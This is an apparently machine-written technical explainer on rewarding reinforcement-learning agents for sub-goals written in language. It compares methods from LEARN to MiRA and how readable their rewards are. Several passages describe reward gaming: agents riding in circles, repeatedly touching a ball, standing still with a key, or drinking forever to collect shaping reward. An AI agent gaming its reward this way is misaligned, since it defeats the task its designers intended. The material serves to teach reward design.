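# Sub-goals written in language as auxiliary objectives: how far they make an agent's reward interpretable

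## What does it mean to reward an agent for sub-goals written in words?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error, guided by numerical scores, called rewards, instead of worked examples. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment (the layout of a game board, say), takes an action and receives a reward. It chooses each action using a rule called its policy, which is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

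The agent learns to maximise reward over the whole task, so an action that pays nothing now can still be the right one. Goyal, in *Using Natural Language to Aid Task Specification in Sequential Decision Making Problems*, defines the return at step t as the discounted sum of rewards from that step on:

Gₜ = Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + γ²Rₜ₊₂ + …

Rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds about 0.37 to the return measured from the start. The best policy has the highest expected return.

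The simplest way to express a task as a reward is to reward only success. This task reward is easy to write down but sparse, meaning that it is zero almost everywhere. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) gives two reasons why agents learn slowly from it. Until the agent first happens to reach a reward, it has nothing to learn from and acts more or less at random. When a reward does arrive at the end of a long sequence, it is hard to tell which actions led to it. In the worst case, the slowdown is exponential in the length of the delay.

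Agents built on large language models have the same problem. *HIPIF* (2026), a method for training them on long tasks, starts from the observation that the final reward does not show whether the agent chose an unsuitable sub-goal or carried out a sensible one badly.

### A key, a door and a green square

The example throughout is *Door Key*, a test environment for reinforcement learning from the Farama Foundation. The agent stands in a grid of at most 16 by 16 squares and has to pick up a key, unlock a door with it and reach a green square on the other side. It can turn left or right, step forward, pick up an object or toggle the door. The other two of its seven actions have no use here. The agent receives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

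An agent that reaches the square in half the allotted time gets a reward of 0.55, but one that fetches the key, unlocks the door and then runs out of time gets 0, the same as if it had spun on the spot. If success required ten particular actions in a row, an agent choosing at random among seven would hit on them about once in 280 million attempts. Many routes lead to the square, so the real odds are better, but the Farama Foundation warns that the sparse reward makes the task difficult for classical algorithms.

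Designers respond by adding extra rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Here is some guidance for the first leg of the task as a numeric shaping term, that is, a formula over the variables that describe the state:

extra reward per step = −0.02 × (distance to key) + 0.5 × (has key) − 0.01

The distance counts squares and drops to zero once the agent carries the key. "Has key" is 1 if the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. The last number is a small penalty on every step to discourage delay. The weights are illustrative, as in a designer's first attempt. The agent receives −0.09 per step when it is four squares from the key and +0.49 per step when it holds the key. A full version would need similar terms for the door and the green square.

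The same guidance, this time for the whole task, fits into three sentences:

1. Pick up the key.
2. Unlock the door.
3. Go to the green square.

Each sentence describes a situation, and the agent receives extra reward for bringing it about. The first two are sub-goals in the strict sense, steps meant to help complete the task. The third is the task itself, so the task reward already covers it.

Researchers used sub-goals long before they wrote them as sentences. *MIRA* (2026) traces sub-goals to hierarchical reinforcement learning, particularly the options framework of 1999. An option is a high-level action with its own starting conditions, policy and stopping condition, and researchers often treat reaching the stopping condition as achieving a sub-goal. None of this requires language, since a designer can define "the agent has the key" entirely in code.

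The early case for using language was mostly convenience. Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019), in *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that people with no training in the field cannot be expected to design intermediate rewards but can easily write "Jump over the skull while going to the left". They turned such instructions into extra reward in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where agents averaged about 1,529 successful episodes in 500,000 steps with the extra reward and 903 without it. *Reward-Zero* (2026) also argues that hand-crafted rewards may capture only part of the behaviour the designer has in mind, and so teach the agent something else.

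This use of language differs from instruction-following. According to Goyal, language is the only signal that communicates the task in instruction-following, while in reward shaping it supplements a reward that the environment already provides. The text an agent reads and the reward it receives can be independent, as *Door Key* shows. The agent's observation includes the sentence "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal", but the reward formula does not use that sentence. A designer can also reward an agent for picking up the key without giving it any text to read.

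### Two meanings of "auxiliary objective"

Researchers use the term "auxiliary objective" for anything an agent trains on besides the task reward, and this covers two quite different arrangements. One is the extra reward for reaching a sub-goal:

total reward = task reward + λ × extra reward

where λ sets how much the extra reward counts. The other is an extra prediction task. It leaves the reward alone and changes the loss, the number that training makes as small as possible:

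total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + β × prediction loss

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016) is an early example of the second arrangement. Its agent, UNREAL, used the same network to play, to learn how its actions could change the pixels on its screen, and to predict the reward at the next step. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that these auxiliary tasks can affect the policy only indirectly. They shape the features that the network extracts from its input, and better features may lead to better actions.

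Prediction tasks can also involve sub-goals in words, which makes them easy to confuse with rewards for sub-goals. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale as Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to output a short templated text at every step, giving its position, its goal, its current sub-goal, whether its last action had brought it closer, and what it was carrying. The simulator supplies the correct text, so humans don't need to label anything. In the key-and-door task, such a network would learn to output that its sub-goal is to pick up the key. Getting this sentence right would lower its loss, but the prediction task would not reward it for fetching the key.

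That difference may matter in practice. On the hardest group of their 60 grid-world tasks, where some earlier step required the agent to line up two objects, agents failed with and without the prediction task. Nasir and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a reward for lining up the objects. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by adding such a reward.

Extra rewards are the main subject from here on. Prediction tasks come back only where they throw light on what an agent has learned.

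### From a sentence to a payment

A sub-goal written in words does not reward an agent by itself. Carta, Oudeyer and colleagues (2022), in *EAGER*, list what a human expert normally has to engineer first: a set of sub-goals or other auxiliary objectives, a way to tell which of them are relevant and when the agent has achieved them, and an appropriate reward. Counting the wording of a sub-goal and its origin separately, there are four parts.

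| Part | In the key-and-door task | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the sentence | A designer writes it, or a language model proposes it after reading the mission | A person's or a model's judgement |
| The sentence | "Pick up the key." | Plain language |
| Completion test | A line of code checks whether the agent is carrying the key | A rule, a classifier, a similarity score or a language model's judgement |
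| Payment rule | 0.5, once per attempt, at the moment of pick-up | Numbers and conditions |

Only the sentence that states a sub-goal is entirely in plain language. In *RDA* (2026), for example, a system that designs rewards for simulated bodies, a model that handles both images and text receives an instruction, such as to walk to a package and push it with both hands, and splits it into readable subtasks. It then writes code that computes a reward from the state of the simulator, as a weighted sum with one component per subtask. A person can read the list of subtasks in a few seconds, but the agent is trained on the reward computed by the code and its weights.

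Carta and colleagues go further in removing the expert. Their system turns an instruction into a question by hiding one word, and a second neural network predicts that word using only what the agent has done so far. If the prediction is correct, the agent receives a reward in proportion to the network's confidence. They call the resulting objectives "easily interpreted" because they are in natural language. That is fair for the questions, but the completion test is a network trained on example runs, and nobody can work out its confidence, and therefore the size of the reward, by reading the question.

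The rule for when a sub-goal gives reward can cause problems even when everything else is correct. The has-key flag in the numeric formula adds 0.5 on every step, so an agent that picks up the key and stands still for ten steps collects 4.9, several times the maximum task reward. The sub-goal "Pick up the key" has the same fault if it gives reward on every step that the agent has the key, and a reader can't tell this from the wording.

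### What "interpretable" means here

Devidze defines the interpretability of a reward as how easily people can understand and diagnose it. This is close to what a designer needs, but it is difficult to measure. Part of the thesis instead uses sparseness as a proxy, on the idea that a reward with non-zero values in fewer states is easier to understand. The proxy is reasonable for rewards that are tables of numbers, but less useful for sub-goals written as sentences, because one vague sub-goal could be harder to diagnose than five precise ones.

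As a working definition, a reward is interpretable to the extent that a person can read the objective, predict which behaviour it will reward, and find and correct a fault in it. How interpretable it is therefore depends on the reader. An engineer can easily read the numeric formula above and, with a little arithmetic, discover that it rewards the agent for standing still. The correction is to reward the flag once, when it changes from 0 to 1. Someone who has never seen a reward function can read "Pick up the key" as well as the engineer can, but needs to know how completion is tested and rewarded before predicting how much reward the agent will get.

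Interpretability is only one of the things a designer wants from a reward. Devidze also compares families of rewards by whether they speed up learning and whether the best policy under the new reward is still best for the original task. Rewarding only success is interpretable and keeps the best policy the same, but it makes learning slow. Hand-crafted rewards for sub-goals are interpretable and speed up learning, but they don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Potential-based shaping, a mathematical form of extra reward, provides that guarantee under stated conditions, but Devidze rates it hard to interpret because it attaches a number to every combination of state and action. The sub-goals in this comparison are readable because there are few of them and each marks a recognisable event, and neither property requires them to be written in words.

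A reward can also be made readable without language. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats interpretable reward functions as a separate line of work, and most of the methods it describes are mathematical. Some, for example, look for sparse or smooth functions, and others arrange the reward as a decision tree in which each branch tests a state and an action and each leaf returns a number. Readable rewards are needed because, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), most models that learn to score an agent's output are black boxes that produce scores or critiques without an explanation a person could check.

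Interpreting an agent's reward is different from interpreting the trained agent. *ReShap* (2026), a method for making policies interpretable, includes a study of how well people can interpret the agent. Participants see situations from Atari games and a readable version of the agent's policy, then work out which action the agent would take. In a similar test for a reward, people would see a list of sub-goals and a recording of some behaviour, then work out how much reward the agent received. Someone could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other. The sub-goal "Pick up the key" identifies a rewarded event, but not whether the policy responds to the key's shape, its colour or the corner of the grid where it usually lies. Two agents could differ in this way and still collect the same reward throughout training.

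## How does a sentence become a reward?

A sentence becomes a reward when some procedure compares it with what the agent has done and turns the result into a number. Researchers have built this procedure in many ways since 2019. In the early designs, people or the environment supplied the text, and a purpose-built network compared it with the agent's behaviour. From 2023, large language models began to write the text, and in some designs they also judge the behaviour. In the two designs from 2026, the agent is also a language model.

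### Comparing behaviour with an instruction

Goyal and colleagues derived the extra reward in *Montezuma's Revenge* from a network called LEARN, which estimates whether an agent's actions fit an instruction. To train it, they cut recordings of human play into 2,708 three-second clips and had online workers describe each clip as an instruction, which gave them 6,870 usable descriptions.

LEARN does not see the screen. Its inputs are the instruction and the share of steps on which the agent has used each action so far, such as 40% "left" and 20% "jump". Its output is the probability that the two are related, and the extra reward depends on how that probability changes:

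φ = P(related) − P(unrelated)

extra reward = γ × φ(now) − φ(one step earlier)

The reward is a form of potential-based shaping. If the probability of "related" rises from 0.5 to 0.7, φ rises from 0 to 0.4 and the agent receives about 0.4 (with γ = 0.99). If the probability then falls back to 0.5, the agent loses the same amount.

The test had 15 tasks. In each one, the agent had to travel from a fixed start to a fixed goal past various obstacles. The extra reward made learning significantly faster in 11 tasks and slower in one, with no clear difference in the other three. On average, agents with the extra reward needed about 358,000 steps to collect as many successes as agents without it did in 500,000.

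LEARN only counts actions, so the instruction "Jump over the skull while going to the left" rewards a certain amount of jumping and moving left, whether or not a skull is nearby. Goyal and colleagues suggest this was good enough because most objects in the game allow only one kind of interaction. In *Door Key*, the same method could reward an agent for trying to pick things up from empty squares.

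*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) rewards an agent for completing simpler instructions on the way to a harder one. The paper uses BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with instructions in simple artificial English. For example, an agent told to "put the red ball next to the blue box" gets a reward for completing "go to the red ball". ELLA decides when to give these rewards using two classifiers, which are networks that give a yes-or-no answer.

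The completion classifier predicts from the state whether the agent has completed a simple instruction. Mirchandani and colleagues trained it in advance on about 15,000 labelled examples for each kind of simple task. The relevance classifier predicts whether a simple instruction helps with the task at hand, and it is trained while the agent trains. At first, ELLA treats every simple instruction as relevant. Each time the agent succeeds, ELLA records which simple instructions it completed and keeps only those it also completed in earlier successes on the same task. An agent might pass a green key and a grey box before its first success, but after several successes "go to the red ball" may be the only instruction left.

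The agent receives a fixed bonus λ for each relevant instruction, at most once per episode (one attempt at the task). If it goes on to complete the task, ELLA subtracts the bonuses from the final reward, with an adjustment for discounting. A bonus of 0.1 at step 20 costs the agent 0.135 if it succeeds at step 50, so the success is worth exactly what it would have been without the bonus. An agent that fails keeps its bonuses. They must therefore be small enough that a failed attempt can never be worth more than a success:

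λ < γᴴ × r_H ÷ n

H is the maximum number of steps, r_H is the task reward for succeeding at the last step, and n is the number of simple instructions. One BabyAI task had 36 simple instructions and a limit of 128 steps. With γ = 0.99, the bonus would have to stay below about 0.015, while a quick success gives a reward of almost 20. Mirchandani and colleagues show that a designer who knows more about the task, such as how long a good solution takes, can safely use a larger bonus, which can speed up learning.

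The ELLA paper compares ELLA with LEARN and with ordinary training on six tasks, with three runs of each method. Agents learned faster with ELLA on four of the tasks. In one of these, which was close to *Door Key*, the agent had to find a key of the right colour before it could open a door, and ELLA learned to reward picking up that key. ELLA brought no gain on a set of tasks that required little more than walking to an object. The gain was marginal on a set with over 1.5 million possible instructions, where the same instruction rarely came up twice and the notes stayed unreliable.

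A designer using ELLA still has to choose the simple instructions and label examples of them. EAGER (Carta et al., 2022) avoids both steps by turning the instruction itself into questions. A program hides each noun and adjective in turn, so "Put the red ball next to the blue box" yields four questions. Each question adds to the reward only once, when the question-answering network first answers it correctly. Completing the instruction cancels this extra reward, as in ELLA.

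The network can also indicate that there is no answer yet, which makes lucky guesses less likely. Carta and colleagues trained it to do so by pairing some example runs with questions about other tasks. In their four BabyAI tasks, agents mostly learned at least as fast as with ELLA, and the network needed 7,500 example runs per task, half as many as ELLA. It didn't have to be very accurate either, since agents learned at similar speeds once it answered more than 56% of the test questions correctly. The questions don't capture order, so if the instruction is to do one thing before another, the agent can collect the extra reward in either order.

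### Choosing which goals to reward

LEARN, ELLA and EAGER all start from an instruction that describes the task. Many environments have no such instruction but print short messages about events. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) used those messages as goals in MiniGrid, the family of grid worlds that includes *Door Key*, and MiniHack, a set of tasks built on the dungeon game NetHack.

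Most messages have nothing to do with the task. The MiniGrid tasks had 652 possible messages, and an agent needed only 6 to 12 of them to succeed. When Mu and colleagues rewarded agents equally for every message, the agents failed to learn. In their method, L-AMIGo, a second network called the teacher instead picks one message at a time as the agent's goal. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the environment prints that message.

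The teacher's own reward depends on how long the agent takes to reach the goal. At a difficulty threshold of 10 steps, the teacher is rewarded when the agent needs 15 steps and penalized when it needs 5 or never gets there. Each time the agent completes ten goals in a row at the current difficulty, the threshold rises by one step. Part of the teacher also estimates which goals are possible, so it learns not to propose "go to the red door" in a room without one.

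Across 13 tasks, L-AMIGo performed 47% better than AMIGo, an earlier version whose goals were grid coordinates. Mu and colleagues then replaced every message with an arbitrary number, so that "go to the red door" became goal 1 and "go to the blue door" goal 2. Agents still did fairly well, though they did 32% better with the original messages. Much of the benefit therefore came from grouping many different states under one label, which works even if the label isn't readable.

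L-AMIGo can only choose messages that the environment has already printed, and the agent has to produce them word for word. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, removed both limits by letting a language model write the goals. At each step, their method, ELLM, works as follows:

1. A captioner, a program that describes the environment in words, writes a caption of the current state. In *Door Key*, it might be "You see a key and a locked door."
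2. A language model receives the caption, a list of verbs the agent can use and the question "What do you do?" It replies with a few goals, such as "pick up the key".
3. ELLM deletes any goal that the agent has already achieved in this episode.
4. The agent acts, and another captioner describes what happened.
5. A sentence encoder, a network that turns text into a list of numbers, encodes this description and each of the goals.
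6. ELLM calculates how similar the description is to each goal. If the highest similarity is above a threshold, the agent receives that similarity as its reward. Otherwise it receives nothing.

The measure in the last step is cosine similarity. If E(c) is the encoded caption of the event and E(g) the encoded goal, then

similarity = E(c) · E(g) ÷ (‖E(c)‖ × ‖E(g)‖)

It equals 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and is close to 0 when they have little in common. Suppose that the threshold is 0.9 and the goal is "pick up the key". An event with the caption "you picked up the key" might have a similarity of 0.95 and pay 0.95, while "you picked up the ball" might reach only 0.75 and pay nothing. The similarity thus decides both whether the agent has achieved the goal and how much it receives. (These numbers are illustrative.)

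Deleting achieved goals ensures that the agent is rewarded for each goal at most once per episode. This prevents the fault in the numeric formula for *Door Key*, which rewarded an agent on every step for holding the key. Du and colleagues found the deletion essential to the method.

Du and colleagues mainly tested ELLM in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which players collect materials and make tools. They expanded the list of actions so that agents could also attempt pointless things, such as eating a zombie. During pretraining, the agents received no task reward, only the reward from ELLM. They learned to unlock about 6 of the game's achievements per episode.

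Two comparison agents help to explain that result. One received an exact reward for every sensible goal and reached 9 achievements. The other received an exact reward for every goal that could be stated, including senseless ones, and stayed below 3. Both could earn each goal's reward only once per episode, so the difference came from which goals were rewarded. ELLM's completion test was less exact than the second agent's, so its advantage over that agent came from the language model's better choice of goals. Two standard methods that reward novelty without using goals also stayed below 3. ELLM fell short of 9 partly because the language model missed some useful goals and the similarity test sometimes rewarded the wrong event.

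Du and colleagues also checked whether pretraining helped with seven specific tasks in Crafter. Continuing to train the pretrained agent worked badly. Training a new agent and taking half of its exploratory actions from the pretrained one worked better. With this approach, ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks, although results varied widely between tasks and runs. In Housekeep, a simulation of tidying a house, ELLM agents did better during pretraining in three of four rooms, with the largest gains in the two rooms where the language model was best at judging where things belong.

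ELLM depends on captions. The simulator can supply them without extra effort, but in other settings somebody has to train a captioner, and Du and colleagues concede that this may take more work than writing a reward function by hand.

### From a comparison to a score

ELLM keeps each goal in words until it gives the reward. In *MOTIF*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) instead used a language model to compare events in the full game of NetHack, which shows a text message on about 10% to 20% of its screens. They collected messages from games played by other agents and gave them in pairs to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, which chose the better message in each pair or declined to choose.

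Klissarov and colleagues then trained a smaller network to give each message a score r that agreed with these choices. The scores predict how likely Llama 2 is to prefer message a to message b:

P(a preferred to b) = eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ ÷ (eʳ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᵇ⁾)

If finding a key scores 2 and bumping into a wall scores 0.5, the predicted probability that Llama 2 prefers the key is 82%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. From then on, Llama 2 plays no part, and the agent's reward comes from the small network:

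reward = r(message) ÷ Nᵝ if r(message) is at least ε, and 0 otherwise

N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode, β controls how quickly the reward for a repeated message shrinks, and ε is a threshold that removes low and unreliable scores. With β = 1, the reward for a message's third appearance is a third of the reward for its first.

Agents trained only on Motif's reward scored higher in the game than agents trained on the game score itself. In the hardest task, where the agent must find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon, agents trained on both Motif's reward and the task reward succeeded about 30% of the time. No earlier method had made real progress on that task without human demonstrations.

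This design's reward is harder to interpret than ELLM's. The prompt, the messages and Llama 2's explanations of its choices are all in plain language, but the reward itself is the output of a network, and there is no list of sub-goals to check it against. Because the network sees only the message, anyone with a copy could feed it messages and list their scores. They could then see which events it rewards more than others, but they couldn't tell from the scores why it does so.

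Ruiz-Gonzalez, Andres and colleagues (2024), in *Words as Beacons*, chose a payment rule that needs no network. A language model sees the whole grid at the start of an episode and lists the sub-goals in order, each with its coordinates. The agent, which sees only the 7 × 7 squares in front of it, pursues them one at a time. For each one it completes, it receives

sub-goal reward = 1 − (steps taken to achieve it ÷ steps allowed in the episode)

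total reward = task reward + 0.2 × sub-goal reward

An agent that takes 40 of 200 steps to reach the key gets a sub-goal reward of 0.8, which is multiplied by a weight of 0.2 and adds 0.16 to its total. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues kept the weight low so that the agent would not rely too heavily on sub-goals that might be wrong.

On MiniGrid tasks, the agents trained by Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues needed 30 to 200 times fewer training steps than agents trained with AMIGo or L-AMIGo. Some of that advantage depends on the set-up. Querying a language model in every episode would have been too expensive, so the researchers queried it on 1,000 sample levels of each environment and measured how often it made mistakes. For most of the training, they started from correct sub-goals and introduced mistakes at the measured rate. A designer without a source of correct sub-goals could not copy this procedure.

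Agents found it harder to learn from sub-goals given as sentences, which an encoder turned into 384 numbers, than from a code of three numbers for an object's type, colour and state. They did about as well when they received the reward without seeing the sub-goals. When they saw the sub-goals but received no reward for them, they failed on the tasks with the longest wait for a reward. Their success therefore depended mostly on the reward, and they didn't need to read the sentences behind it.

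### Milestones for language-model agents

GRPO, a common method for training language-model agents, has the model attempt the same task several times and then makes the actions from the better attempts more likely. If an agent finds the right object, heats it and then puts it in the wrong place, the method makes all of its actions less likely, including the correct ones. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that 39% of attempts in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, completed at least one intermediate step but received no reward.

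BEACON uses milestones, which are sub-goals that a program can detect, to divide each attempt at a task into segments. In ALFWorld, the program looks for patterns in the environment's replies, such as confirmation that the agent has picked up or heated an object. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it looks for moves to a page closer to the right product. ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, reports its own sub-goals. A person can easily put these milestones into words, but no part of BEACON compares a sentence with the agent's behaviour.

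When the agent reaches a milestone, BEACON rewards every action since the previous one, giving more to later actions:

reward for action at step t = R × γᵏ⁻ᵗ

Here R is the reward for a milestone, k is the step at which the agent reaches it, and γ is 0.95. For a first milestone at step 10, the action at step 10 receives R, the one before it 0.95 R and the action at step 1 about 0.63 R. Actions after the last milestone of a failed attempt receive nothing. BEACON then compares the final result of the attempt with the results of other attempts at the same task, compares the reward for each action with the average among attempts that reached the same milestone, and adds the two comparisons together.

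With a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, BEACON succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. The rates were 75.6% and 56.8% in WebShop, and 45.3% and 21.1% in ScienceWorld. The gap was widest on the longest ALFWorld tasks, where BEACON succeeded on 92.9% and GRPO on 53.5%.

Further tests in ALFWorld suggest that the choice of milestones matters a great deal. With milestones at random points, the success rate was 74.2%, about the same as with GRPO. With half of the real milestones missing, it was 82.8%. Giving every action before a milestone the same reward lowered the success rate to 71.8%. When agents learned from milestones alone, without the comparison of final results, it fell to 23.4%, because they learned to reach milestones in ways that led to failure later. All these figures come from single training runs and 128 test attempts, so differences of a few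 percentage points mean little, but the main differences are much larger.

Writing a detector for each milestone is harder on real websites, where every task has its own steps. Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both to write the sub-goals and to check them. For a task that involves copying a software project, the sub-goals include clicking the "clone" button and choosing a connection type. Their training method, MiRA, is unrelated to the similarly named MIRA.

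The sub-goals do not pay directly. MiRA first turns them into a measure of progress between 0 and 1. Suppose that a successful attempt has three sub-goals, that the agent completes the first two at steps 2 and 4, and that the attempt ends at step 9. Progress is 1/3 at step 2, 1/2 at step 3 and 2/3 at step 4, and then rises steadily to 1 at step 9. A network learns to estimate this progress from the current web page and the agent's earlier actions. The agent's extra reward is the change in that estimate, multiplied by a weight α:

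extra reward = α × (estimated progress after the action − estimated progress before it)

On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on realistic websites, Gemma 3 (an open model with 12 billion parameters) succeeded on 6.4% of tasks before training. Imitating example solutions raised this to 30.9%, and training with MiRA then raised it to 43.0%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from imitation. A fairer comparison is with WebRL, a reinforcement-learning method without sub-goals that started from the same imitation-trained model. It reached 35.1%, which is about 13 fewer tasks than MiRA.

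Sub-goals also helped without any training, as part of the agent's plan rather than as a reward. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used them as a checklist while it worked, its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%.

The researchers checked how well the sub-goals tracked success. The share of completed sub-goals was a good guide. Given one successful and one failed attempt, it ranked the successful one higher about 84% of the time. Requiring every sub-goal to be completed was a weaker test. Among attempts that met this requirement, 79% succeeded, and about 40% of successful attempts had skipped at least one sub-goal.

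Wang, Gooding and their co-authors present explicit milestones as more reliable than the "soft" scores of learned reward models. That is fair for the sub-goals, since a person can check each one. But the agent's extra reward comes from a learned estimate of progress, which is also a soft score. A reader can't tell from the list of sub-goals why a particular click raised the estimate by 0.1 and not 0.05.

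### The designs side by side

The success rates do not show which design is best, because the researchers used different tasks and baselines. It is easier to compare how much of each reward a person can read. The last column of the table includes rules and formulas simple enough to work through by hand.

| Design | Who or what writes the text | What tests completion | How it pays | What a person can read |
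|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEARN (2019) | A person | A network that compares the instruction with the mix of actions so far | Discounted change in the network's score, at every step | The instruction |
| ELLA (2021) | The environment gives the task instruction; a designer chooses the simpler ones | A trained classifier; another classifier judges relevance | Fixed bonus, once per simple instruction per episode, cancelled on success | The instructions, the notes on which ones are relevant, and the payment rule |
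| EAGER (2022) | A program that hides words in the task instruction | A question-answering network | In proportion to the network's confidence, once per question, cancelled on success | The questions and the answers |
| L-AMIGo (2022) | The environment; a teacher network chooses among its messages | An exact match with the environment's message | 1 for each completed goal | The goals, the test and the payment rule, but not the reasons for the teacher's choices |
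| ELLM (2023) | A language model | Cosine similarity between the goal and a caption of the event, with a threshold | The similarity itself, once per goal per episode | The goals and the captions |
| Motif (2023) | A designer writes the prompt; the game writes the messages | None; a network scores each message | The score, if it is high enough, reduced for repeated messages | The prompt, the messages and the language model's comparisons |
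| Words as Beacons (2024) | A language model, whose mistakes the researchers mostly simulated | Presumably a rule applied to the grid, since each sub-goal has coordinates | 0.2 × (1 − share of allowed steps used), once per sub-goal | The sub-goals and the payment rule |
| BEACON (2026) | A designer defines milestones in code, or the environment supplies them | Hand-written detectors or the environment's own signals | A reward for every action that leads to a milestone, larger for later actions | The milestones, the detectors and the payment formula |
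| MiRA (2026) | A language model | The same language model; a network then turns its verdicts into an estimate of progress | Change in estimated progress, at every step | The sub-goals and the verdicts on them |

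## Why are sub-goals in words easier to check than numeric shaping terms?

Checking a reward means working out which behaviour it will encourage and comparing that with the behaviour the designer wants. For a numeric shaping term, this requires a calculation over the agent's whole attempt at the task. Someone who knows the task can do much of the checking for a list of sub-goals by reading it, although they can't determine from the list how much reward each sub-goal should earn.

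### Checking the formula and checking the list

The numeric term for fetching the key in *Door Key* adds 0.5 on every step the agent holds the key. To judge it, a reader must know what each variable measures and in what units, how the weights compare with the task reward, and how strongly the agent discounts later rewards. The reader must then work out which behaviour yields the highest total reward.

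Suppose that the designer has noticed the agent standing still with the key and has cut the weight from 0.5 to 0.05. The agent has now unlocked the door and is one step from the green square, where it would receive a task reward of about 0.9. Standing still pays 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 per step. If the time limit is far off, the discounted total is

value of standing still ≈ 0.04 ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 this comes to 0.4, so the agent does better by finishing, but with γ = 0.99 it comes to 4, so the agent does better by standing still. Whether the new weight works therefore depends on the discount factor, which does not appear in the formula.

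"Pick up the key" and "Unlock the door" are easier to discuss than the formula because each describes something that either happens or doesn't, and anyone who has seen the task can ask whether it helps. A player who has never programmed might point out that the door is already open in some levels, and the designer can then delete the second sub-goal without changing the first. If some levels contain two keys, the designer can change the first sub-goal to "Pick up the key that matches the door". To make the same change to the formula, the designer has to find out what "has key" covers, perhaps define a new variable, and then redo the calculation.

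Rewording a sub-goal can change the reward without new code only if the completion test uses that wording, as it does in ELLM and MiRA. BEACON's detectors are hand-written, so they would keep detecting the old milestone until somebody rewrote them.

The list can also make the bonuses easier to check. If each of the two sub-goals adds 0.1, once per attempt, the extra reward can never exceed 0.2. An agent that has received both bonuses still gains at least 0.1 by reaching the square, and it gains nothing by waiting. A reader can check this without searching for the best policy. But this advantage comes from giving each bonus only once, so a has-key flag rewarded only once has it too. The wording helps people who can't read the code see which events are rewarded and object to them.

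### Two sensible rewards that failed

Even a shaping term that is easy to understand can fail. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it extra reward for progress towards the goal. The agent was not penalised for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles and collect the extra reward on every lap.

The same fault is easy to build into *Door Key*. Suppose the agent receives 0.02 for every step that brings it closer to the key and nothing for steps that take it further away. An agent that walks around a block of four squares gets closer to the key on two of its four moves. Including turns, each lap takes eight steps and earns 0.04. Over 400 steps, the agent can complete fifty laps and earn 2, about twice the largest possible task reward.

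Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a similar failure in football. The designers rewarded their agent for touching the ball because possession matters in the game. The agent learned to stay next to the ball and touch it as often as possible. Ng and colleagues traced well-known faults of this kind to extra rewards that are not potential-based. Potential-based rewards are the form that leaves the best policy unchanged under stated conditions.

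Both cases show how hard it is to predict the effect of adding rewards together. They are weaker evidence for writing sub-goals in words, because "Touch the ball" is as readable as "Pick up the key". A designer who wrote that sentence and rewarded every touch would have trained the same agent. Rewarding it only once per attempt would have removed the incentive to keep touching the ball, but also given the agent little guidance for the rest of the match.

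### How experts misjudge numeric rewards

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had found the same practice in research on self-driving cars. Eight of the research teams whose papers it examined explained how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had adjusted a weighted sum until the agent behaved satisfactorily. Only one of the ten papers the study focused on stated its reward, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step in full. Readers of the other nine lacked the information to work out which behaviour the reward favoured.

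Booth and colleagues ran their main experiment in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and should spend as few of them as possible hungry. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

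A reward in this world consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows three examples. The first only expresses the task. An expert in the study submitted the second. Singh, Lewis and Barto found in 2009 that the third worked best in a version of the task without a time limit.

| State of the agent | The task itself | An expert's reward | Best reward in the 2009 work |
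|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The best policy under the expert's reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though this reward looks the more reasonable of the last two because it is highest when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and lowest when it is both. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps from the water. If the agent is lucky and doesn't become thirsty on the way, it collects 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 while walking, then about 10 for ten or so meals, and then loses 9 on the way back. The trip yields roughly 3.7 in about 28 steps, compared with 8.4 for drinking for 28 steps.

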